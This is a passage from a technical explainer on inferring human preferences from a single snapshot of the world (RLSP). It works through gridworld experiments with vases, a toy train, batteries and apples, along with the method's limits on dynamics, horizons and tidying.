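The result also depends on λ. Suppose RLSP infers a weight of −w on broken vases. In the 20-step example, the short route gives the robot two more steps at the purple door than the detour does, worth 2λ, but it leaves the vase broken for 18 steps, which subtracts 18w. The robot therefore takes the detour only if λ is below 9w. But if λ is too small, the robot stays where it is. Suppose it starts at the door that Alice walked to, and RLSP has inferred that being there is worth 0.4 per step. Staying for 20 steps earns 8 and taking the detour to the purple door earns 13λ,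 so the robot leaves only if λ is above about 0.62.

Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method they compared. Lindner and colleagues multiplied the inferred reward, rather than the specified reward, by λ and raised λ from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they knew the specified reward alone led to the wrong behaviour. Someone with a new household robot would not know that. Passing these tests therefore means that a suitable λ exists, but not that the robot could have found it without help.

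Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three other policies:

- The *specified reward* policy does exactly what Alice asked for and nothing else.
- The *deviation* policy adds a penalty proportional to $\lVert f(s) - f(s_0) \rVert$, the distance between the current features and those of the observed state (the published formula has a plus sign in front of this term, although the text describes a penalty).
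- The *relative reachability* policy penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing, a measure that comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

### The vase on the shortest path

In the room with the near vase, the features are the number of broken vases, whether the person or robot is standing on a carpet, and the location of each door. Alice walked to the door at the top of the room without stepping on the vase. From this, RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases and a small positive weight on carpets. Shah and colleagues don't give numbers for these weights. With the inferred weights added to its instruction, the robot walked around the vase to the purple door.

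The negative weight on broken vases follows from the argument by elimination, but the carpet weight does not. In a later account of the example, Lindner and colleagues point out that the robot would observe the same state whatever Alice thought of carpets, and they conclude that RLSP infers nothing about her view of them. In the 2019 experiment, however, RLSP did infer something, because paths to the top door usually cross the carpets. If the robot knows where Alice started, most of the pasts that fit the observed state include some time on a carpet.

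A smaller version of the room shows how this turns into an apparent preference. Suppose Alice can either cross a carpet to the top door or cross bare floor to a corner, and the robot finds her at the door. A weight $c$ on carpets and a weight $d$ on the door both make this outcome more probable, and only their sum matters, because her path has reward $c + d$. The standard normal prior favours two moderate weights over one large one, so the best fit gives both weights the same value, about 0.34.

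Now suppose Alice is equally likely to have come from the other side of the room, where bare floor leads to the door and a carpet leads to the corner. Liking carpets would make her more likely to reach the door from the original side and less likely to reach it from the other. These effects cancel, so the best carpet weight is zero, and the door's weight rises to 0.40.

Shah and colleagues found much the same when they replaced the known start state with a uniform distribution over all states. The carpet weight went from slightly positive to very slightly negative. They say that RLSP had overfitted to the few trajectories consistent with the known start. The mistake was harmless in this room because the robot still went to the purple door and kept the vase intact. It would matter more if a robot with muddy wheels had to choose between carpet and bare floor.

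Both penalty methods also keep the near vase intact. The deviation policy avoids breaking it because that would change the number of broken vases, and relative reachability does so because the damage is permanent. If the room has $n$ squares and one vase, there are $2n$ states, one for each combination of the robot's position and the vase's condition. The robot can reach all of them while the vase is intact, but only $n$ once it is broken. Krakovna and colleagues define the penalty as the average loss of reachability over all states, so the penalty is ½ for breaking the vase and zero for walking around it.

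Neither penalty uses any evidence about Alice, so both would protect a vase that she wanted to throw away. Krakovna and colleagues describe a test in which ignoring the purpose of a task leads to odd behaviour. A vase on a moving conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. A penalty for any departure from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing gives it a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. But Shah and colleagues used the original version of the penalty, which compares the robot's whole course of action with doing nothing throughout.

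In the near-vase room, only the specified reward policy fails. The room therefore doesn't show that inferring preferences works better than penalising change.

Lindner and colleagues found that AverageFeatures fails here even though it uses the snapshot. This method ignores the past and rewards the robot for resembling the observed state, making each feature's weight proportional to its value in $s_0$. The snapshot contains no broken vases, so the weight on broken vases is zero and the robot breaks the vase. They attribute this to a quirk of the encoding, since counting *unbroken* vases would probably have given the right behaviour.

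RLSP doesn't have this problem. With a single vase, counting unbroken vases instead of broken ones only reverses the sign of the weight that RLSP infers. Deep RLSP, the 2021 version that samples pasts, also avoided the vase.

### A vase out of Alice's way

In the other room, Alice starts in the bottom left corner. The vase is far from the shortest path to her goal, but it stands on the robot's path to the purple door. RLSP infers a weight close to zero on broken vases, and the robot walks over the vase. The specified reward policy also walks over it. Both penalty methods avoid the vase because they don't take into account where Alice has been.

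Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that Alice could have broken this vase only on a very long trip, and that such trips contribute little to the likelihood. The gradient leads to the same conclusion. For an intact vase, it is minus the expected number of steps with the vase broken under the model. If Alice has almost no reason to go near the vase, that number is close to zero even when she doesn't care whether it breaks.

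Shah and colleagues then gave RLSP a uniform distribution over start states in this room too, and the robot avoided the vase. Under this distribution, Alice might have started at the purple door, in which case her shortest path to the black door would have gone over the vase. If she did start there, the unbroken vase is evidence that she took care to avoid it.

To see how much this helps, suppose Alice is equally likely to have started on any of ten squares and can meet the vase from only one of them. From that square she has two routes, equally good except that one goes over the vase and leaves it broken for four time steps. The table gives the weight RLSP would infer under a standard normal prior, and how small λ must be for the robot in the earlier 20-step example to take the detour.

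| What the robot assumes about Alice's start | Inferred weight on broken vases | The robot takes the detour if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vase was in her way | −0.49 | λ is below 4.4 |
| Ten possible squares, one with the vase in her way | −0.10 | λ is below 0.9 |
| The vase was not in her way | 0 | never |

When the robot is unsure of the starting state, it gets some of the evidence it would have if it knew Alice had needed to avoid the vase. This helps with the far vase, where a known start provides almost no evidence, but it weakens the evidence with the near vase. Shah and colleagues found that RLSP inferred a smaller penalty on broken vases in the near case under a uniform distribution over starting states, because many of the possible starts gave Alice no chance to break one.

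The robot's success with the far vase may also depend on λ being in a narrow range. With a weight of −0.10, the robot takes the detour only if λ is below 0.9. If being at Alice's door is worth 0.4 per step, as in the earlier example, λ must also be above 0.62 or the robot will never leave.

### Is the far vase a failure?

Shah and colleagues present the far vase as a limitation of RLSP, which cannot identify side effects that Alice would never have caused. The robot fails the test because it breaks something she values. In the appendix to their 2021 paper, Lindner and colleagues instead say that the room is meant to show what an algorithm *can't* learn. The vase is so far away that its survival is hardly evidence about Alice, so an algorithm should not learn anything significant about whether to break vases. They treat Deep RLSP's failure to learn anything about the vase as the correct result.

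The 2021 interpretation is right about the inference. If Alice started in the bottom left corner, she would probably have left the room in the same state whether she loved the vase or had never thought about it, so an algorithm would have no basis for inferring a strong preference from this snapshot.

But the 2019 interpretation is right about the robot, which still breaks a vase that Alice wanted to keep. As with the dust, the robot treats a lack of evidence as indifference. A robot that kept track of its uncertainty could ask her or take the detour, which adds two time steps. Shah and colleagues suggest using the full range of plausible rewards to plan more cautiously and to identify questions for Alice, but they did not test this.

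They say that more varied pasts prevent overfitting, and use this to explain both the robot's success with an unknown start and the disappearance of the carpet weight. This is a good explanation for the carpet, where knowing the start led RLSP to infer a preference that the snapshot didn't support. It is less convincing for the far vase, where a weight near zero was the right conclusion from the information the robot had.

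Alice started in the bottom left corner. The robot that isn't given this information does better because its inference includes pasts that didn't happen, some of which required her to protect the vase. It also does better because the true reward penalises broken vases. If Alice had been indifferent to them, the same inference would have sent the robot on a needless detour, and the robot given her starting position would have scored higher.

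Leaving the start state unknown isn't always enough to protect the vase, though. Deep RLSP doesn't use a distribution over start states, yet it learned nothing significant about the far vase. An algorithm also needs to consider pasts in which Alice could have broken the vase, and an unknown start state doesn't guarantee that it will.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. For example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. The same framework covers snapshots if we think of Alice as choosing among all the states she could have reached in $T$ steps.

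Freedman and colleagues found that mistaken assumptions about the available options can make a robot overconfident or underconfident. In the worst cases, it believes the opposite of what it should. Suppose Alice wants to throw out the vase, but it's on a shelf too high for her to reach. A robot that assumes she can reach the shelf will infer that she wants to keep the vase. Freedman and colleagues ran their experiments on demonstrations rather than snapshots, so we can't tell from their results how often RLSP would make this kind of mistake.

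### When the assumed past is wrong

In one of two robustness tests on their gridworlds, Shah and colleagues compared a known start state with a uniform distribution over all states. Outside the vase rooms, some inferred weights changed, but the robot still delivered a battery to a toy train and harvested apples in the worlds that test those tasks. Shah and colleagues conclude that RLSP is quite robust to a uniform distribution, and that designers need not be particularly careful about this choice. The far vase is an exception, because the assumption about Alice's start determined whether the robot broke it.

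In the other test, Shah and colleagues varied $T$, the number of steps that RLSP assumed Alice had taken. The robot then planned with the inferred reward over a separate, fixed horizon, and they again measured the true reward it earned as a share of the best possible. They used the uniform distribution over start states because a wrong horizon is often incompatible with a known start. For example, if Alice started eight squares from where the robot finds her, she couldn't have got there in three steps. The probability of the snapshot would then be zero for every θ, and RLSP would have nothing to maximise.

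The assumed horizon also limits Alice's opportunities to break the vase. With $T=2$, she can have started no more than two steps from where the robot finds her. If the vase is farther away than that, she had no chance to break it, and a near vase provides no more evidence than a far one. A horizon that is too long strengthens the evidence that she wants the vase intact. In the experiments, it harmed performance only on the apple and battery tasks.

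Shah and colleagues report that, as the assumed horizon becomes less accurate, performance gradually falls to what the robot would achieve with the specified reward alone. They conclude that "RLSP does not hurt". This is plausible because, if the snapshot provides little evidence, the prior keeps the inferred weights close to zero, so the combined reward weights $\theta_{\text{final}}$ are almost the same as $\lambda\theta_{\text{spec}}$.

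In the vase rooms, however, the specified reward leads the robot to break the vase, so falling back to that reward is still worse than having no robot. A robot might do even worse than one that just follows Alice's instructions if it confidently misjudges what she could have done, as with the vase on the high shelf.

Shah and colleagues also caution that the robustness they found may be specific to their gridworlds. People often make long plans, and a robot that assumes too short a horizon may consider only part of one. Shah and colleagues think the robot could then infer bad rewards, especially if it also knows little about where the person started. For instance, a robot that arrives while Alice is repainting her kitchen and considers only the past hour might infer that she wants her furniture covered with dust sheets.

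## The toy train and its batteries

In the vase rooms, nothing changes unless Alice or the robot changes it. Shah and colleagues built two more gridworlds around a toy train that circles a track by itself, so Alice causes only some of what the robot observes. In one, Alice only had to leave the train alone, while in the other she had to use up a battery to keep it running.

### A train that moves by itself

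The first of these worlds is a room with vases, carpets and a train that breaks if anyone steps on it. Shah and colleagues added one feature for whether the train is broken and one for each place it could be on the track. The specified reward again includes only the purple door, while the true reward also penalises broken vases and broken trains.

The test follows a suggestion from Krakovna and colleagues for checking whether a method can tell a robot's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. Their version is set in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square after each of the robot's actions, and a customer eats it when it reaches the end of the belt. The robot can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. When they penalised relative loss of reachability compared with the starting state, the robot removed the dish, because eating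 the sushi can't be undone. The robot left the dish on the belt when they instead compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

RLSP inferred negative weights on broken vases and broken trains, and no weight on any particular train location. The robot walked over a carpet on its way to the purple door, but not over a vase or the train.

The weight on broken trains comes from the same reasoning as for the vase near Alice's path, because she could have stepped on the train but it is still running. The location weights cancel out much as the weight on dust did, because a working train reaches the same squares at the same times whatever Alice wants. They don't cancel exactly, since Alice could have stopped the train in place by breaking it, but they stay close to zero as long as she was unlikely to do that.

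The deviation policy broke the train immediately, because a moving train keeps changing the features. Suppose the track has eight squares. Whenever the train is away from its square in the snapshot, one location feature has dropped from 1 to 0 and another has risen from 0 to 1, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. The train returns to that square every eighth step, so the average distance is about 1.24. If the robot breaks the train before it leaves the square, only the "broken" feature differs and the distance is 1 at every step, so breaking the train keeps the room closer to the snapshot on average.

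Lindner and colleagues report that AverageFeatures fails here too. As with the near vase, the snapshot contains no broken objects, so the method puts no weight on them.

Relative reachability succeeded, and its robot took the same path as RLSP's. It doesn't penalise the train's movement, because the train would have moved even if the robot had done nothing. It does penalise breaking the train, because a broken train can reach only one of its sixteen possible conditions (running or broken on each of eight squares). So this world, like the room with the near vase, gives no reason to prefer RLSP to a well-designed penalty.

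It does count against a prediction by Krakovna and colleagues, who expected RLSP to interfere in changing environments because they thought it used the snapshot as a baseline to preserve. But RLSP uses the snapshot as evidence about Alice, and the train's position was not evidence of anything she wanted. The train differs from the sushi in the restaurant, though, because it comes back to every square, while the sushi is gone for good. Shah did not try RLSP in the restaurant or its companion worlds and thought it would very likely fail there, because no one has spent time arranging those worlds to suit themselves.

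### Using up a battery

For the second world, Shah and colleagues removed the vases and carpets, made the train unbreakable and added batteries. The train stops if it runs for 10 steps without a new battery. The robot can pick up a battery and put it in the train, but nobody can get more batteries once these are used. There were two batteries when Alice started. In the snapshot, there is one battery and the train is running. The features are the number of batteries, whether the train is running, and the locations of the train and the doors.

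Alice wants the robot to be at the purple door and the train to be running. She tells the robot both things in the *easy* variant but mentions only the door in the *hard* variant.

| Policy | Toy train | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specified reward | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Deviation | fails | succeeds only with a small penalty | fails |
| Relative reachability | succeeds | succeeds only with a small penalty | fails |
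| RLSP | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

An example shows why the penalties fail. Suppose the robot acts for 15 steps and the train has enough charge for 8 of them. Delivering the battery would keep the train running for the other 7, but the robot would spend 3 steps away from the door. If each step with the train running and each step at the door is worth 1, delivery gains 4. Now add a penalty of β for each step the battery is missing, say 12 steps from when the robot picks it up. In the easy variant, the robot delivers the battery only if 12β is less than 4, which means β must be below one third. In the hard variant, the instruction gives no reward for the train, so delivery loses 3 at the door and another 12β in penalties, and the robot leaves the battery alone at every value of β.

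Krakovna and colleagues designed their penalty to allow irreversible actions that a task requires. In their example, a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs. This works only if somebody asks for the omelette. Comparing with inaction makes things worse in the hard variant, because a robot that did nothing would also let the train stop, so the penalty doesn't count the stopped train as harm. The deviation policy does count it, since the train was running in the snapshot, but it also counts the missing battery, and fetching the battery takes time away from the door.

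RLSP's robot picked up the battery and waited at the purple door, leaving only to deliver the battery to the train. This is the first of these worlds in which inferring preferences clearly works better than penalising change. Alice used a battery, which is evidence that she approves of using batteries, and neither penalty uses that evidence.

### Two explanations for a missing battery

RLSP inferred that Alice wants the train to run, but also that she dislikes batteries, which is not part of the true reward. Shah and colleagues explain that the two preferences are "nearly indistinguishable" in this world. The only way to get rid of a battery is to put it in the train, so Alice would act much the same whether she disliked batteries or wanted the train to run.

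Suppose Alice faces a single choice. If she puts a battery in, one battery is left and the train runs. If she doesn't, two are left and the train stops. With weights $r$ on a running train and $b$ on each battery, the first outcome is worth $r + b$ and the second $2b$, so she puts the battery in with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r-b)}}.$$

Only the difference $r - b$ affects the likelihood. As with the carpet and the door, the standard normal prior gives the two equal magnitudes, and the best fit is $r = 0.34$ and $b = -0.34$.

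Both weights favour delivering the battery. In the 15-step example, delivery earns 7 × 0.34 = 2.4 for the train and 12 × 0.34 = 4.1 for having one battery fewer, and loses 3λ at the door. Nearly two thirds of that gain comes from a preference for fewer batteries, which Alice doesn't have.

The robot behaves correctly because it has the same options Alice had. In a home with a drawer full of spare batteries and a bin, the same weights would reward it for throwing the spares away. The published result is a tick in a table, but a test that scores only the robot's behaviour in Alice's world can't detect this error.

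The snapshot contains some evidence against the dislike, since one battery is still there. If Alice could just as easily have put in both batteries, and the second would not have made the train run any longer, the best fit is $r = 0.29$ and $b = 0.06$, so the dislike becomes a very slight liking. RLSP inferred a dislike in the experiment, which suggests that Alice had little opportunity to use the second battery in the past it simulated.

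AverageFeatures makes the opposite mistake. Lindner and colleagues report that it infers batteries should not be used up. The snapshot contains a battery, so the method rewards having one, and the robot lets the train stop. With Deep RLSP, the robot delivers the battery to the train.

### A battery at the 98th step

These results assume a known start state. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with a uniform distribution, the weight on broken trains in the toy train world became slightly more negative, perhaps because Alice would have started closer to the train in some of the possible states and had more chances to break it.

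In the battery world, Alice's inferred dislike of batteries became slightly weaker, because in some of the simulated pasts the missing battery was already gone when she arrived. Her inferred attitude to the train changed more. The set-up implies that Alice inserted the battery exactly two steps before the snapshot. If the train had started with very little charge, it would have stopped before then, and Alice would have let it stop even though she could have supplied a battery earlier. Such pasts make her seem indifferent to the train, so RLSP gave the train losing charge a weight that was close to zero and, if anything, positive.

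The robot still delivered the battery in both variants. In the easy one, Alice's instruction is enough to explain the delivery. In the hard one, neither the instruction nor the inferred weight on charge gives the robot a reason to keep the train going, so it seems to have done what Alice wanted almost entirely because of its mistaken dislike of batteries.

A horizon that is much too long does make the robot perform worse. Suppose RLSP assumes that Alice has been acting for 100 steps. Nobody can replace a used battery, so she can't have been changing batteries every ten steps. The snapshot fits only a past in which she waited until the 98th step to put the battery in. She would have done this much earlier if she had wanted either to run the train or to get rid of the battery. Shah and colleagues note that no reward function explains the wait well.

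In a real home, a train running for a hundred steps would be easy to explain, because Alice would buy more batteries. The long horizon causes trouble here only because the gridworld's rules don't let her replace used batteries. RLSP's conclusions about Alice depend throughout on rules like this one.

### What happens without anyone's help

In both train worlds, the robot has to know the dynamics. It knows that trains go round the track on their own and that batteries don't end up in trains unless someone puts them there, so it can attribute the battery's placement to Alice and the train's position to its automatic motion. Shah and Krasheninnikov say that the method "relies heavily" on this knowledge. The robot can't learn the dynamics from the snapshot, because a single state doesn't show how anything changes.

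Shah gives an example of what happens when a robot's model of the dynamics is wrong. The robot can tell dusty vases from clean ones, but its model doesn't include the fact that dust settles on vases by default. When it finds a dusty vase, it infers that Alice actively wants the vase to be dusty.

We can quantify this with the earlier three-step example, in which one unit of dust settles at each step and the correct weight on dust is zero. If the robot assumes that dust appears only when Alice chooses to add it, it will conclude from three units that she chose to add dust three times in a row. With a standard normal prior, RLSP infers a weight of +0.84, nearly as strong as the −0.92 it inferred for broken vases after three steps. The robot would treat cleaning dust off the vase as almost as bad as breaking it. It couldn't detect the mistake from the snapshot, because the fitted reward explains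 the dust quite well.

Ignoring dynamics altogether would not solve the problem. Shah considers a robot that just looks for regularities in the observed state and preserves them. Seeing many intact vases and no broken ones, it would try to keep vases intact. But most cliffs don't have warning signs near them, so the same robot might stop people from putting up signs. To tell these two regularities apart, the robot has to know that vases break easily when people are careless, while a cliff stays without a sign unless someone makes the effort to put one up.

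### How much the dynamics can settle

Shah is not very worried that RLSP requires knowing the dynamics, because how the world works is an empirical question that doesn't depend on anyone's values, and a powerful AI system should understand it well. This is a good reply to the objection that RLSP assumes what it is meant to discover. A robot can learn that dust settles by watching it, without knowing whether Alice minds dust.

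The reply leaves open how accurate the robot's understanding has to be. Shah also expects small errors in the dynamics, the features or the available actions to cause large errors in the inferred reward, and expects this problem to be worse for RLSP than for IRL on extensive recordings of behaviour. Lindner and colleagues replaced part of the known dynamics with learned models, but found it hard to train good enough models even for simulated robots.

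Theoretical results on ordinary IRL support the same conclusion. As with the gentler robot and the sturdy vase, two rewards that fit the same behaviour can favour different actions when the dynamics change. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that changing a single transition can make one reward favour taking a certain action as often as possible and the other as rarely as possible. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a wide range of models of behaviour, an arbitrarily small difference between the dynamics during learning and during use can remove any guarantee that the learned reward will be suitable.

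These proofs don't apply directly to RLSP because they use rewards that depend on what an action leads to, which RLSP rules out. But Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards helps only if the person's true reward satisfies the restriction. If Alice minds carelessness around vases even when nothing breaks, her reward doesn't satisfy it. The dust example also goes wrong without such rewards. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) bounds how far errors in learned dynamics can distort a reward learned from people's comparisons. The bound requires the influence of earlier states to fade quickly, which rules out a vase that stays broken.

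Even with accurate dynamics, RLSP could not infer some preferences, such as the one for oxygen in the atmosphere. Shah and colleagues say the atmosphere suits people *in spite of* what they do. A robot with a perfect model of the atmosphere would correctly conclude that human effort did not produce the oxygen, so RLSP would infer no preference for it. The atmosphere suits people because evolution adapted them to it, but RLSP uses only people's choices to explain the state it observes.

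Shah adds that RLSP might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide, a mistake similar to the one about batteries. People burn fuel for heat and transport, and carbon dioxide is a byproduct, just as Alice's battery count fell because she wanted the train to run. If the features include both warm houses and carbon dioxide, and the two rise together, a model will attribute part of the reward to each. Knowing the chemistry of combustion doesn't help, since that chemistry is why they rise together. The robot would need evidence from situations where people could have one without the other, such as homes with electric heating. Shah and colleagues think the atmosphere has limited relevance to household robots, but that preferences of this kind may become important for more capable systems.

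## Collecting apples and tidying a room

Alice gives the robot an incomplete instruction in the vase and train worlds, but no instruction in the remaining gridworld. Shah and colleagues set the specified reward to zero there, so anything useful the robot does must come from what RLSP inferred from the snapshot.

### Two apples in a basket

This world has a basket and three trees that grow apples. The basket was empty when Alice started, and the robot finds two apples in it. The features are the number of apples in baskets, the number on trees, whether the robot is carrying an apple, and the robot's location. According to Lindner and colleagues, the true reward is 1 for each apple in the basket.

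RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative weight on apples on trees, and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. The robot then harvested apples, which the other policies weren't rewarded for doing. The specified reward policy acted arbitrarily. The deviation policy did nothing, because its reward could never exceed zero and doing nothing achieved that. Relative reachability didn't harvest apples either.

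This result is a little surprising, given RLSP's bias toward the status quo. The number of broken vases can't go below zero, but a basket with two apples has room for a third. A positive weight on the number of apples makes three better than two, even though Alice never had three.

For the same reason, the robot can't learn when to stop. Alice may have picked two apples because she wanted exactly two, but a reward that is linear in the number of apples can't represent that preference. The test would not reveal this mistake, since the true reward also goes up with every apple.

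The weights on carrying apples and on apples left on trees are spurious. Every apple in the basket came off a tree and Alice carried it there, so RLSP divides the credit among all three features, much as it did with the battery and the train. This is harmless in the gridworld because all three weights reward harvesting. In a real orchard, a negative weight on apples left on trees would give a robot a reason to pick unripe fruit.

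When Lindner and colleagues repeated the test, Deep RLSP's robot also kept collecting apples. AverageFeatures led the robot to put apples in the basket too, but it rewarded staying where the robot started, so the robot avoided the furthest tree.

How much two apples reveal about Alice depends on how long she had to pick them. Suppose she chooses among ten activities at each step, and one of them puts an apple in the basket. If each apple is worth $w$ per step, a standard normal prior gives these results:

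| Steps Alice is assumed to have acted | Apples if she were indifferent | Inferred $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −0.05 |

The robot did worse on the apple task when Shah and colleagues made the assumed horizon too long. Their explanation is essentially that Alice could have collected many more than two apples in 100 steps, so two suggest that she didn't care much about collecting them. A longer horizon has the opposite effect for an intact vase, because the longer the vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that Alice was taking care not to break it.

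An unknown start state also weakens the inference, since the apples may have been in the basket before Alice did anything. When Shah and colleagues used a uniform distribution over start states, they found a smaller positive weight on apples in the basket, though the robot still harvested well. In the five-step example, $w$ falls from 0.55 to 0.38 if the basket was equally likely to start with no apples or one, and to about zero if it was equally likely to start with none, one or two. RLSP evidently had more evidence in the gridworld than in this example.

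### Shoes, mess and moving boxes

Putting apples where Alice has been putting them is similar to tidying up, which is the obvious use for a method like this. But neither the 2019 paper nor the 2021 paper tests a robot on tidying a room. Tidy and messy rooms appear only as illustrations.

The most favourable example comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which models many kinds of human behaviour as choices. Shoes don't line themselves up at an entrance. Someone made the effort, so the row is evidence about what that person wants.

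Suppose there are three pairs of shoes, and each pair has one neat position and four untidy ones. Someone who didn't care would leave all three pairs neat only once in 125 times. If the robot has a single feature that counts untidy pairs, RLSP infers a weight of −1.45, which also gives the robot a reason to straighten a guest's shoes. If it has a separate feature for each pair, each weight is only −0.67, and the robot learns nothing about the guest's shoes. So whether RLSP infers a general preference for neat shoes depends on the features someone chose.

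A messy room is harder to interpret. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his room, and say it would be hard to infer how clean he would ideally like it to be. Suppose Bob had one free evening and spent it working. If the robot's model leaves out the work, RLSP infers a weight of −0.40 on a clean room, as though Bob mildly preferred the mess. If the model includes the work and gives it a value of 3 to Bob, the weight is −0.05.

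Knowing about the work therefore removes most of the false preference but doesn't reveal the real one, because Bob would probably have made the same choice whether a clean room was worth 0 or 1 to him. The robot may have no other task and could clean without taking up Bob's evening, but it can't infer from the snapshot that he wants a clean room.

In Shah's example of a more basic problem, a robot arrives the day before Alice moves house, when her living room is full of boxes. RLSP might infer that she likes having boxes there, when in fact she packed them for the move.

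The error comes from RLSP's finite horizon. RLSP stops counting Alice's reward when the robot arrives, so it can't treat anything she did before then as preparation for later. Shah says this was a mistake with no good reason behind it. The team had followed maximum causal entropy IRL, where the assumption is more reasonable because the data are demonstrations. They noticed the problem when the project was nearly finished, and the results were good enough that they didn't redo the work.

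To see what the assumption does, suppose Alice chooses whether to pack. Boxes are worth $b$ for each step they are in the room, and her new home is worth $h$ for each step she lives there. If her plan ends at the snapshot, only $b$ can explain the packing, and RLSP infers $b = 0.40$. If the plan continues, with the boxes there for one step and Alice in the new home for the next ten, packing is worth $b + 10h$. The best fit is then $b = 0.03$ and $h = 0.33$, much closer to the truth.

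So extending Alice's plan past the snapshot would largely fix the example, but only if the features include the new home and the robot knows that a move is possible, neither of which it can see in a room full of boxes.

### Rooms that several people share

These examples also assume that one person is responsible for the room. Lindner and colleagues note that in any realistic environment, many people act at once and each limits what the others can do. They expect this to require new algorithms.

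For example, Alice wants the heating at 18 degrees and her flatmate Ben wants it at 22, so they have settled on 20. RLSP would look for the preferences of a single person who likes 20 degrees. If Ben then went away for a month, the robot would have a reason to keep the flat at 20 degrees, which neither of them wants.

Inferring separate preferences for Alice and Ben would create another difficulty, because each might gain by misrepresenting what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) considers this problem for a robot that watches several people act, infers a reward for each, and tries to maximise some combination of those rewards. The paper states an impossibility result based on Gibbard's theorem, which concerns strategic voting. The same incentive could arise if the robot saw only a snapshot. For example, if Ben knew how the robot worked, he could turn the heating up to 26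 the night before it arrived.

### Tidying robots that learn from arrangements

In tidying experiments by other researchers, a robot learns from objects people have already arranged. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, hired 72 people to organise household objects in settings such as pantries, fridges and bathroom cabinets. Each person arranged six sets of objects in the same setting. They then gave a model five of a person's arrangements and part of the sixth, and had it place the missing objects.

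Their own method uses a language model to summarise the earlier arrangements as a list of acceptable places for each kind of object. It doesn't simulate how the objects got there. There was little need for that in this test because the participants had placed every object on purpose, whereas in a home some objects are just where someone dropped them.

Models that used both earlier arrangements and the current one did better than models that used either alone. This suggests that a single snapshot leaves out useful information about where people like to keep things, at least for methods that don't reason about the past.

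Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, allow for misplaced objects and for objects that the robot should not put away at all. Their system learns which objects a user keeps together and on which surfaces, and queries a language model when its uncertainty is high. It treats misplaced objects as noise and does not reconstruct the past.

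Collin and Ayub tested their system by having a language model play 30 users with ten styles of organising. One style, "Cluttercore", fills every surface with things on display. A Cluttercore room might look a lot like Bob's, but a robot should leave the Cluttercore room alone and offer to clean Bob's. Knowing whether someone had arranged the clutter or let it build up would help the robot tell them apart. RLSP is designed to answer that kind of question, but no one has tested whether it could do so in a real room. The data also can't show how well Collin and Ayub's system would handle real people's clutter, because no person made any of the arrangements.

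Even a deliberate arrangement may not show what someone likes best. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four considerations behind people's arrangements, including habitual convenience. Alice may keep her keys on the kitchen counter because she always comes in through the kitchen, and she might be happy for a robot to hang them up.

### Keeping the room as it is, or changing it

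People ask a robot to do something because they want something to change, so their requests will often conflict with the reward that RLSP infers. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of Alice asking a robot to clean a messy room. The inferred reward gives the robot no reason to clean it, despite her request.

Shah and colleagues compared two ways of combining the rewards. The *additive* method uses the weighted sum from their main experiments. The *Bayesian* method centres the Gaussian prior on the specified weights instead of zero, and the robot uses whatever RLSP then infers as its final reward.

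Suppose Alice had one chance to clean her messy room and didn't take it, and her instruction now puts a weight of 1 on a clean room. RLSP alone gives a weight of −0.40, so adding the two with λ = 1 gives 0.60. The Bayesian method, which centres the prior on 1, gives 0.40. This is lower because the method treats her instruction as a guess about what she wanted in the past. Someone with a weight of 1 on a clean room would have left it messy only 27% of the time, so the mess is strong evidence against the instruction.

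Shah and colleagues make this objection to the Bayesian method themselves, though the method may look more principled. Its prior assumes that Alice was probably acting on the reward she has just specified. But she is probably asking for a change to a state she has already arranged to suit herself, so her earlier reward should differ from the specified one in predictable ways. The prior still has to favour the specified reward, or the robot would ignore her request.

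They compared the two methods in the vase, train and battery worlds, varying the width of the prior and measuring how much true reward the robot earned. Ordinary planning often produced identical behaviour under both methods, so they also added some randomness to the robot's choices to make differences easier to see. The methods still performed very similarly, with some evidence that the additive one was slightly more robust. They left out the apple world, where the methods are identical because the specified reward is zero. The additive method has the practical advantage that the instruction and the inferred reward can use different features.

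#### Separating Alice's task from her standards

Part of the conflict arises because RLSP infers what Alice was doing as well as what she wants to preserve. In the vase room she was going to the black door, which is no reason for the robot to go there. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting her reward into a *task* part ("go to the black door") and a *frame* part ("don't break vases"). The robot would then drop her task and pursue

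$$\theta_{\text{frame}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}.$$

In the earlier 20-step example, the robot stayed at Alice's door unless λ was above 0.62, because being there was worth 0.4 per step. If that 0.4 is part of her task and the robot drops it, any positive λ makes the robot leave.

The split is hard to find because a single snapshot doesn't show which weights describe a task and which describe a standard. Shah and Krasheninnikov propose using several people who have different tasks but share a frame, or one person whose task changes over time. Shared homes could then help RLSP as well as cause problems for it. If Alice was heading for the black door and Ben for the kitchen, and both walked around the vase, only the vase is likely to belong in the frame.

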